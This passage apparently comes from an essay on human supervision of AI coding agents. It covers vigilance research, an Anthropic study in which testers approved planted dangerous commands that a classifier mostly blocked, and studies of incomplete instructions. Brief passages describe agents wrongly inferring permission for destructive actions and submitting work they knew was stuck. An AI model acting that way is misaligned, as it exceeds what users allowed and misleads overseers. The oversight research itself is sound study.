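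This calculation leaves out the resumption lag. If the supervisor needs a minute to remember what an agent was doing, each visit takes four minutes, and the number of agents falls to (12 + 4)/4, or four. With a lag of three minutes, it falls to (12 + 6)/6, or three. The lags in laboratory puzzles lasted seconds, but a developer who has to reread a plan and a set of changes could well need minutes.

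The lag matters even more as agents improve. An agent that works alone for an hour and then needs three minutes of a person's attention gives a fan-out of 63/3, or 21. But after an hour, the person has much more to catch up on. If catching up takes 12 minutes, the fan-out drops to 75/15, or five. So better agents let one person supervise many more of them only if catching up stays quick.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they apply only when no two agents need the supervisor at once. If all five agents in the original example stop together, the last one waits 12 minutes. A company may not mind, since an idle agent costs little, but the supervisor sees a queue and has a reason to hurry.

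A more serious flaw in the formula is that the fan-out rises when the supervisor hurries. If the supervisor cuts each visit from three minutes to one, it rises from five to 13, even though the supervisor has probably stopped reading. A manager who sets the number of agents by the amount of work completed could easily mistake this hurrying for greater capability.

### Holding requests, saving context and capping the number of agents

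The research suggests some practical measures, though nobody in these studies tested them on the quality of people's verdicts about AI work.

The simplest remedy is to hold an agent's routine questions until the supervisor reaches a natural break, such as the end of a file or a recorded verdict. The residents in the later diagnosis experiments stopped at such a break and did no worse. A short warning before the switch might also help, because it gives people a moment to memorize their next step. Monk and colleagues list the time between an alert and the switch among the factors that affect how people resume a task. Rogelberg reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, advise confining work with AI tools to a set part of the day.

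Some requests can't wait. Klanjšek and colleagues warn against removing interruptions that carry information a patient's care depends on, and an agent that has just overwritten the wrong data should likewise be able to interrupt its supervisor. Someone has to decide in advance which messages are urgent. If the agent decides, it may mark too many messages as urgent or fail to mark one that is.

Saved context should reduce both the lag and the risk of resuming in the wrong place. ParallelPilot's logs save some of this context. They record what each agent has done, but not what the supervisor has already checked, which is what people lost in the UNRAVEL experiment. For the payment code, a list of the five facts would be enough, with a tick beside each one the reviewer has settled. After an interruption, the reviewer should then lose a few seconds reading the list instead of missing a check.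 Reviewers should probably tick the list themselves, given how some ParallelPilot users felt when the tool kept track for them.

A cap on the number of agents is harder to set. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed mostly settled on three out of habit, and nobody measured how many errors they missed. An employer could plant errors, find out how long a review has to take to catch most of them, and put that time into the formula. If a careful review takes 10 minutes, catching up takes two minutes, and each agent runs alone for 24 minutes, the cap is (24 + 12)/12, or three agents. The employer would then have to repeat the test with all three running, because reviewers who catch the errors with one agent may miss them when two others are waiting.

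## Do people who must approve every action notice the dangerous one?

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the user recognises the rare command that should not run. If users miss it because they are tired, breaks and fewer prompts could fix the problem. If they miss it even when fresh, there is a much stronger case for replacing prompts with a machine check, such as the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode.

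Long before AI agents existed, psychologists had found that attention declines during a long watch and that people miss rare things more often than common ones. Both findings are reasons to expect that people who must approve every action will sometimes miss a dangerous one.

### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. Volunteers watched a pointer move in regular steps for two hours, looking for an occasional double jump. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the crews of armoured vehicles, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Many later experiments found a similar decline, with at least half of the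 loss in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth, who published his first results in 1948, also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes helped considerably. So an interruption that makes a code reviewer lose their place may help a person who only has to watch.

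Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Suppose a watcher at first reports 80 of 100 real signals and raises false alarms on 10 of 100 harmless events. If these figures later fall to 60 and 3, the watcher can tell signals from harmless events as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting one, which psychologists call a stricter criterion. If the watcher reports 60 signals but still raises 10 false alarms, the watcher has become worse at telling the two apart, which is a loss of sensitivity.

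Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the fall in detections to a stricter criterion, meaning that people needed more evidence before reporting a signal. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these tasks produce almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion then lowers detections but has almost no false alarms left to reduce, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact is real but think it goes too far to deny every loss of sensitivity. They also mention a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while.

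Performance does not always decline during a long watch. In some experiments, people monitored six to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In another, monitoring three displays made the decline worse.

Unlike the signal on Mackworth's clock, a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers, so nobody misses it by looking away. The user also has to act on every harmless request, whereas Mackworth's volunteers acted only when they saw a signal. A closer match is a test in which people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Klein and Feltmate cite recent work suggesting that errors on this test come from being too ready to press. Users who have clicked "approve" two hundred times could easily develop the same sort of habit.

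### Missing what is rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people as much time as they wanted to search pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained a target, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* soon challenged the obvious explanation that people stop searching too early. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools in pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Among those who couldn't, misses rose from 10% when tools were common to 31% when only 2% of the pictures contained one. Those who could correct themselves missed 10% of the rare tools, but would have missed 27% without their corrections. Many of them had seen the tool but pressed the wrong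 key out of habit.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this explained errors in radiology, where doctors spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But rarity also affects experts who take their time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

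The second reading was in a laboratory, where the radiologists knew they were taking part in a study, so rarity was not the only difference between the readings. Still, they did worse in the clinic, even though one would expect them to try harder for patients who seemed real. They also raised slightly fewer false alarms there (20% against 27%, a difference that could be chance), which is consistent with using a stricter criterion in the clinic.

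*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other things. The effect was larger when people were told after each picture whether they had been right. Most real searches give no such feedback, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem. Small studies also reported suspiciously large effects. But users of agents do get some feedback. They approve a command, nothing bad happens, and the work continues, which may teach them that approving is nearly always right.

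Laboratory studies may understate the problem in one respect, because few of them test targets as rare as those in real life. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

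People can reasonably want more evidence for something rare, but they may ask for too much when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user notices something odd that is 20 times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones. The command is still 98% likely to be harmless, so a user who wants to be right as often as possible will approve it. But if the damage would take ten hours to repair, approving the command leads to an average of 12 minutes of repair work, so the user should check it if checking takes only two minutes.

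### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this directly in the study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but they didn't know what the evaluation was for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

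Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected six that the classifier allowed, so 137 were stopped by both.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
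| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A company that used both human approval and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. That is one extra catch in about 176 sessions. If each session had 50 prompts, people would have had to answer almost 8,800 prompts for each extra catch. Every session in this study contained a dangerous command, but real sessions rarely do, so the number of prompts per extra catch would be far higher in practice.

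The testers were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. They caught 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, instead of six. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so some commands probably look harmless to both people and machines.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like Mackworth's decline, but Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. People who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

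The early figure matters more for deciding whether to repair or replace the prompts. Even if breaks and rotation had removed the whole decline, testers would still have missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The testers had no reason to expect a dangerous command, and most of them may never have been reading closely.

### How far the result carries over

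The testers had little to lose, whereas a developer whose own database is at risk has a reason to read the command and knows which folders matter. Anthropic doesn't describe the testers' programming experience, so some may not have understood what the command would do. Others may have guessed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these testers had not spent months approving harmless requests.

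The gap is so wide that the main comparison holds despite these doubts. If developers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half. The doubts matter much more for the claim that people add almost nothing to the classifier. An expert who caught half of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed would raise the combined catch rate to about 94.5%, and this study can't rule out that such experts exist.

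Each tester saw only one planted command, so about one person in seven may read every prompt while the others read none, or everyone may read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, an employer could find the careful people and give them the job, but in the second, choosing different people would achieve little.

Anthropic also designed this test of its own product. The research company recorded the answers, which makes outright error less likely, but the result depends heavily on which commands count as clearly dangerous. If Anthropic picked the kinds of commands that the classifier's rules describe, it gave the classifier an advantage. The classifier missed 17% of the real cases in Anthropic's earlier test, compared with 11% in this one. An outside group could settle this by choosing the commands itself and testing developers in their own projects.

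The study also leaves out false alarms. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on vigilance, argues that detection rates alone can't separate attention from a bias towards one answer. A classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, and a tester who rejected 14% of prompts at random would match the 13.6%. Anthropic reported elsewhere that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

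There is no figure for how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, they would have been four or five times as likely to reject a dangerous one, so they would not have been answering at random. But it is unclear whether most of them failed to see the danger or saw something odd and let it pass. Clearer prompts would help in the first case, and a lower threshold for stopping would help in the second.

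### What approval rates can and cannot show

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users have stopped reading, though people often cite it as proof. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic first put the share of accepted prompts at 93% and later at 97%, both lower than that.

Users' settings are better evidence that they dislike being asked. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, which in practice allows nearly anything. And 62% of users had at some point switched off all permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything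 on a computer.

Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single actions. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, so a user can compare it with what they wanted. A single command may make sense only to someone who remembers the previous 20.

However, a high rejection rate doesn't mean that users judge plans well. Some reject a sound plan because they thought of another requirement while reading it, or because they prefer a different style. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. If 40 plans in 100 contained a serious flaw, users who rejected 39 at random would stop about 16 of the flawed plans and miss about 24. Their rejection rate would be the same as that of users who had correctly rejected 39 flawed plans. Only a test with flaws planted in the plans could distinguish good judgement from random rejection, and Anthropic's study planted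 commands instead.

Someone who approves a good plan still needs some assurance that the agent kept to it. The agent that used one fruit fly's data for a whole group, for example, could have presented a good plan for averaging across flies.

### From approving to intervening

Experienced users seem to stop approving each action and instead step in when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February, compared users with different amounts of experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

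This combination is the best evidence that experienced users have changed how they supervise rather than lost interest. A careless user would have no reason to interrupt more. But the trend has other possible causes. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start and only changed the setting later. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

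The interruption rate is also hard to interpret. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more in each turn. If its turns contain three times as many actions, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns means users interrupt less often per action. Users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to danger, for example to add a detail they forgot.

Users who rely on intervening face Mackworth's problem more directly than users who answer prompts, because the agent doesn't wait for them. They have to be watching at the right moment, and an agent can delete a folder in less time than it takes to read the command. Most of the developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't follow the agent's reasoning unprompted. Intervention is therefore a reasonable way to stop an agent that is slowly going off course, but a poor defence against a single destructive step. Something else has to block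 those steps or make them reversible.

### Fewer, larger decisions

If people miss dangerous requests because they are rare, the remedy is to show them fewer harmless ones. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous. A user who must approve every action sees one dangerous request in 1,000. At Anthropic's published error rates, the full classifier would block about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. A user who reviewed only the blocked actions would make 48 decisions, about one in six of them on a dangerous action. That is much closer to the conditions in which radiologists missed 12% of cancers than to those in which they missed 30%.

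The user would never see the other two dangerous actions. People who review only the actions a filter flags can correct its false alarms but not its misses, so someone still has to check a sample of the actions it allowed.

Designers can also combine related requests. An agent that needs 12 commands to move a customer database could ask once, stating what data it will copy, what it will delete and when the change becomes irreversible. The user then judges the consequences, which they probably understand better than the commands. The request has to stay short, though, because people can keep only a few interacting conditions in mind.

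For the prompts that remain, letting people take back an answer looks more promising than making them wait before they give it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many remedies that failed to remove the effect of rarity, including a delay before people could answer and a display of the areas they had not yet searched. Fleck and Mitroff's correction key worked because people noticed their mistake just after making it. An agent could likewise wait five seconds after a user approves an irreversible command, so that the user can cancel it. That would help users who click too fast, but not those who never read the command.

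### Planted cases and measured catch rates

Airports already test their screeners on the job. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then immediately notifies the screener that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve the search. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls. About half saw extra pictures, each containing a T, mixed in with the real ones. The others saw a separate block of extra pictures, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the extra pictures. When there were two kinds of target, participants improved mainly at finding the kind the experimenters planted more often. A supervisor who practises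 on planted deletions may therefore get no better at noticing a leaked password.

The method also took many planted targets. The scattered pictures raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach that share among 200 harmless approval requests, an employer would have to add about 67 fake ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in an earlier set of experiments, only a burst of common targets with feedback helped people find rare ones. It also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than having two people read each scan.

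Planted cases are more useful for measurement, which takes far fewer of them. Evans and colleagues' 100 mammograms raised the share of cancers in the clinic only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a plant. An employer could similarly plant commands that should be rejected among the approval prompts. At one planted command in 50 prompts and 100 prompts a day, a supervisor would see 20 in ten working days. If they caught ten, their true catch rate could still be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Ten supervisors would produce 200 results, enough to estimate the team's average to within about seven percentage points, though an average can hide one person who catches nothing. The employer would also have to count how many harmless requests each supervisor rejected, because a supervisor who refused everything would catch every planted command.

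## Can people say what they want an AI to do?

Proposals for supervising AI depend on someone stating what they want. In a redesigned job, a developer still has to tell an agent what to build and what never to delete. Someone also has to write the question that debaters argue about and the rules that a classifier applies. If the wording is wrong, each of these methods can work as designed and still produce something nobody wanted.

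People may know what they want but leave part of it out. They may recognise what they want when they see it but have no words for it. Or they may have no settled wish until somebody asks. Asking questions helps people who forgot to mention something, but it can mislead those who have no opinion.

### Knowing something and leaving it out

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student in psychology at Stanford, had people tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise half the songs. Listeners recognised three of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads as they tapped, and they found it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

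Tapping removes nearly everything that identifies a song, so ordinary speech should do better. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly tested speech in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). Schonwald reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that in 40 pairs, one person read aloud sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun" and tried to convey by intonation who had the gun. The speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous.

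Listeners misunderstood 39% of the sentences, and in 46% of those cases the speaker thought they had understood. When listeners did understand, speakers thought they hadn't only 12% of the time. These rates imply that speakers thought they had been understood about 72% of the time, compared with the actual 61%. This gap is much smaller than Newton's, but listeners were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so neither side had a reason to check.

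People who overheard the speakers and knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate how well the listeners had understood. Keysar thinks the effort of speaking makes it hard to notice what is unclear. If so, a colleague who knows the goal may be better able to judge whether an instruction to an agent is clear than the person who wrote it.

People with the same training can still fail to get their main point across to each other. The University of Chicago's *All research*, a page of summaries of psychology experiments, describes hospital interns handing over their patients at the end of a shift. The interns rated the handovers as good, but for 60% of patients the incoming intern did not recognise what the departing intern considered the most important piece of information.

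Instructions to agents have similar gaps. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions left out something the work turned out to need. They judged that an agent could have worked out 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself, and that the rest had to come from the user.

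### Knowing how without being able to say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge. People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but can't explain how they do it. An experienced editor may likewise see at once that a paragraph is too pushy but be unable to give a rule for identifying the next one.

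An argument from neuroscience suggests why this might be common. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thinking doesn't require it. Some people who have lost most of their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what others believe. In brain scans of healthy people, the regions that process language show little activity during such tasks.

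If Fedorenko and her colleagues are right that people can think without language, a person who writes an instruction often has to translate a goal that was not in words to begin with. Their argument doesn't establish how much gets lost. Language may even convey such goals well, since the researchers also argue that the structure of languages makes communication efficient. Some goals, such as complying with a tax rule, are verbal from the start. The loss is probably worst for matters of style, taste and practised skill.

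### Making up a preference when asked

Polanyi's editor has a stable standard but can't express it. The psychologist Paul Slovic studied people who had no stable standard. In experiments he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, asking in two ways can produce different preferences, and neither is a true preference the person already held.

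In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the ratings developers use in RLHF. They looked for cases where the same person had rated very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 36% did.

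One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first case a non-attitude, meaning the rater had no opinion to report. They call the second a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater is thinking about. They classified 25 of 44 conflicting ratings of identical material as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. However, they distinguished the two partly by whether the material gave anyone a reason for a preference, so we shouldn't read much into their finding that bland material produced only non-attitudes.

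Inconsistent raters also judged harm differently, on average, from consistent ones. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing inconsistent raters should not shift the ratings in one direction.

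This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, and this alone could make consistency correlate with high scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

Ratings that change can still contain information. If a rater prefers answer A to answer B in three situations out of four, the reward-model formula scores A about 1.1 higher than B, which fairly describes a weak preference. Changeable ratings are harmful when they depend on something irrelevant. One PluriHarms rater scored a request for help with dangerously increasing a nuclear reactor's power at 100 in one wording and zero in another. A model trained on many such ratings could learn to react to the wording.

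### A one-line request

Liu and colleagues use an example much like the earlier one about payment code. An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's records show that when a payment times out, the bank has usually taken the money but its reply has been lost.

An agent that follows the request literally sends the payment again after each timeout. If the bank had already taken the money in 90 of 100 such cases, 90 customers pay twice. A simple test would pass, because the checkout now completes. A better agent reads the records first, finds the earlier charge, and completes the order without charging the customer again.

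The owner left out the rule that each order should be charged once, and did not know what the records showed. Suppose the owner also has a feeling about how long customers should wait, and hasn't considered what should happen if the bank never replies.

| Unstated condition | Why the owner did not state it | Where an agent could find the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each order is charged only once | It seemed too obvious to mention | By asking the owner |
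| A timed-out payment has usually gone through | The owner did not know | In the payment records |
| The wait must not feel too long | The owner has no figure in mind | In the owner's reaction to a trial version |
| What happens to the order if the bank never replies | The owner has not decided | Nowhere yet |

The payment records show that an instruction can fall short even when the writer expresses everything they know. More practice at writing prompts would not have helped this owner, who needed to learn something about the shop.

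### What incomplete instructions do to the result

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that stated only some of them. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt did not state it. In 41.1% of cases, they still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

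Writing every requirement into the prompt made models less likely to follow each one. They followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model. These models are old, and newer ones probably cope better with long lists, but a developer who writes ten pages of instructions still can't assume that the agent will follow every line.

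People also tend to give instructions in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including coding and school mathematics. Each complete instruction was split into small facts, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. For example, the user first asked how long a boy needs to make enough snowballs, and later gave his speed, his target and the rate of melting. The models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the complete instruction at once.

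Models did almost as well when they received all the reworded pieces at once, so the new wording explained little of the drop. Their best attempts were only about 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early, and then stick to it when new facts arrived. Two turns were enough to produce the effect.

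Later experiments found similar losses in newer models. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 75 tasks from a simulated developer who started with a vague request and added requirements after inspecting the work. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given complete instructions and 26.7% when working with the simulated developer, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. A model assigned causes to the failures, and about a third of those causes were forgotten requirements. About 12% were requirements that the simulated developer had never mentioned, so a small part of the fall was not due to the agents.

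*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports that in 40% to 73% of coding tasks, six models broke something over eight turns that had worked earlier. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) also reports a decline on real patients' medical questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question, although this may be because follow-up questions are harder.

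Most of these experiments used simulated users, who may reveal facts in an unnatural order or fail to notice that an agent has gone wrong. The effect is also avoidable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer, and found at least one model that kept nearly all of its performance when it received the question in pieces.

### When the agent asks

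When users leave out something they know, the natural remedy is to ask them. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that asking the user improved results on vague coding tasks by up to 74% compared with not asking. But agents have to notice that something is missing before they can ask, and they are poor at this.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 300 tasks, each with three to five facts missing or unclear. In one task, an agent had to count "quick" pit stops in a motor-racing database that did not define "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human, who answered if the question was about one of those facts. Models succeeded in 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but in 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

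OpenAI's models rarely asked questions and proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing gaps, but in 45% of one class of failures it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. The tasks are deliberately hard, because an agent fails if it misses a single fact. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding useful questions and penalising irrelevant ones, it became better at both asking questions and completing tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned a general skill.

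The simulated human in this test always knew the answer and never minded being interrupted. A real supervisor with three agents running has to leave other work to reply, and may answer carelessly. Asking also doesn't help when the user doesn't know the relevant facts. And if the shop owner has no view about unanswered payments, they may say yes to whichever question the agent asks, whether it's "Should I cancel the order to be safe?" or "Should I keep the order open for the customer?" An agent that explains the consequences of both options at least gives the owner a basis for deciding.

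### Examples and drafts

Polanyi mentions a method police used with witnesses who could recognise a face but not describe it. The witness picked noses, mouths and other features from a collection of pictures, and the police assembled a likeness from them. Examples likewise let people who supervise AI convey what they want when they cannot describe it. The 2017 paper that introduced learning from human comparisons reports that about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

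But an example doesn't show which of its features matter. A developer who shows an agent three good error messages may get short messages when they wanted polite ones. Examples also cover only the situations somebody thought to include, so they would have revealed the double charge only if one of them involved a timeout. And they don't protect against made-up preferences, since the raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM were also reacting to concrete answers.

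People can also react to a draft of the actual task, but the evidence that this helps them say what they want is mixed. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks with five requirements each, and the first instruction left out most of the requirements. After each failed submission, a simulated user saw a consequence, such as a customer who had paid twice, and wrote a new instruction. The eight strongest models met all five requirements in 3% to 28% of tasks on the first submission and in 23% to 63% by the fourth. Given complete instructions, they met all five in 61% to 83% of tasks on the first submission.

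Drafts recovered much of the loss, but slowly. Models never fixed 37% of the requirements that users complained about. They often fixed the case in the complaint without finding the underlying rule, for instance by refunding one customer without changing the retry code. In a real shop, each round would also have cost someone money, so this method suits work that people can test safely.

A draft can also create the preference it is meant to reveal. Slovic's work would suggest that someone who had no idea what they wanted may settle for something close to the first version. Showing people two quite different drafts should reduce this risk, though none of these studies tested that.

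A user who discovers new requirements while reading a draft will probably get a better result by writing a complete instruction and starting a new conversation. On four of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the facts one at a time, 76.6 when they were all repeated at the end of the same conversation, and 90.9 when it received them together at the start of a new one. One of the developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from experience.

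### Agreeing on a plan

A plan is easy to revise because the user sees it before the agent has changed anything. In the trials by Raghavendra and colleagues, the best models' plans covered more than 80% of the goals that the developer had not yet stated. However, the model that graded these plans was lenient, and it found lower coverage when it graded the first code.

Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan before starting work. Planning did not increase the share of tasks in which any model met every requirement, and for two of them the share fell slightly. The models often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. No person read these plans, so the experiment shows only that planning does not replace finding out what the task requires.

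Claude Code users often reject plans, so they can evidently find problems in them, but they may be worse at noticing what a plan leaves out. The instruction "retry the payment after a timeout" looks complete to an owner who doesn't know that a payment can go through even if the reply never arrives. Adding "I am assuming that a timed-out payment took no money" gives the same owner a specific claim to check. Plans would probably be more useful if agents listed their assumptions.

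### How much can a model infer?

The best reply is that people have always given incomplete instructions, and capable assistants fill in the rest. Models already do much of this. In the tasks by Liu and colleagues, the first instruction covered an average of 0.7 of the five requirements, or about 14%, yet the eight strongest models met between 42% and 69% of the five on the first submission. Yang and colleagues found that models followed 65% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts without being told to, so people may not need to write much of what they put in prompts.

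Models do better when told to look beyond the request. When Liu and colleagues told models to inspect the project and treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, they scored 16 to 34 points higher than when told to treat the instruction as complete. The gain over an ordinary prompt is probably smaller, since few people tell a model to treat their instruction as complete.

Models are worst at guessing unstated requirements that apply only in certain circumstances. In the study by Yang and colleagues, they reliably guessed 71% of unstated requirements about format but only 23% of conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. Conditional requirements, like the rule about timed-out payments, are also easy to miss in review because most examples look fine without them. A model's guesses can also change without notice. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely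 to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this.

Models also did worse when a mistake caused no visible failure. The strongest models in the study by Liu and colleagues achieved 56% to 81% of the score they got with complete instructions on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. Running faulty software often exposes the fault, while an experiment without a proper control group runs without an error. The agent that used one fruit fly's data for a whole group showed that supervisors also need the most help with mistakes of this kind.

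When instructions leave gaps, an agent can do much more damage by wrongly inferring permission to delete a shared folder than by guessing the wrong date format. Anthropic's classifier made most of its known misses by wrongly inferring that the user had agreed to an action. Agents should therefore have more freedom to guess how a user wants something done than to guess what the user has allowed.

As models improve, they should get better at finding facts in records and recognising common wishes, but they cannot discover a decision that nobody has made. If an agent handling a shop's orders never gets a reply from the bank about one of them, it has to hold or cancel that order, and either choice sets a policy for the shop. The owner should at least learn that there was a choice.

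## Does putting reasoning into words improve a judgement?

Many oversight schemes involve asking people for reasons, even for judgements they can make but not explain. Some developers ask raters to justify their choices, Mitchell and colleagues want supervisors to answer a question before a risky step, and anyone who splits an argument into parts has to write the parts down. Writing helps people keep track of more facts than they can hold in memory. But it can also make a verdict worse, or leave a bad verdict unchanged and supply convincing reasons for it.

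### Notes as extra memory

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the term as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task. People do it when they take notes, draw diagrams, set a phone reminder for an appointment or tilt their heads to look at a rotated picture.

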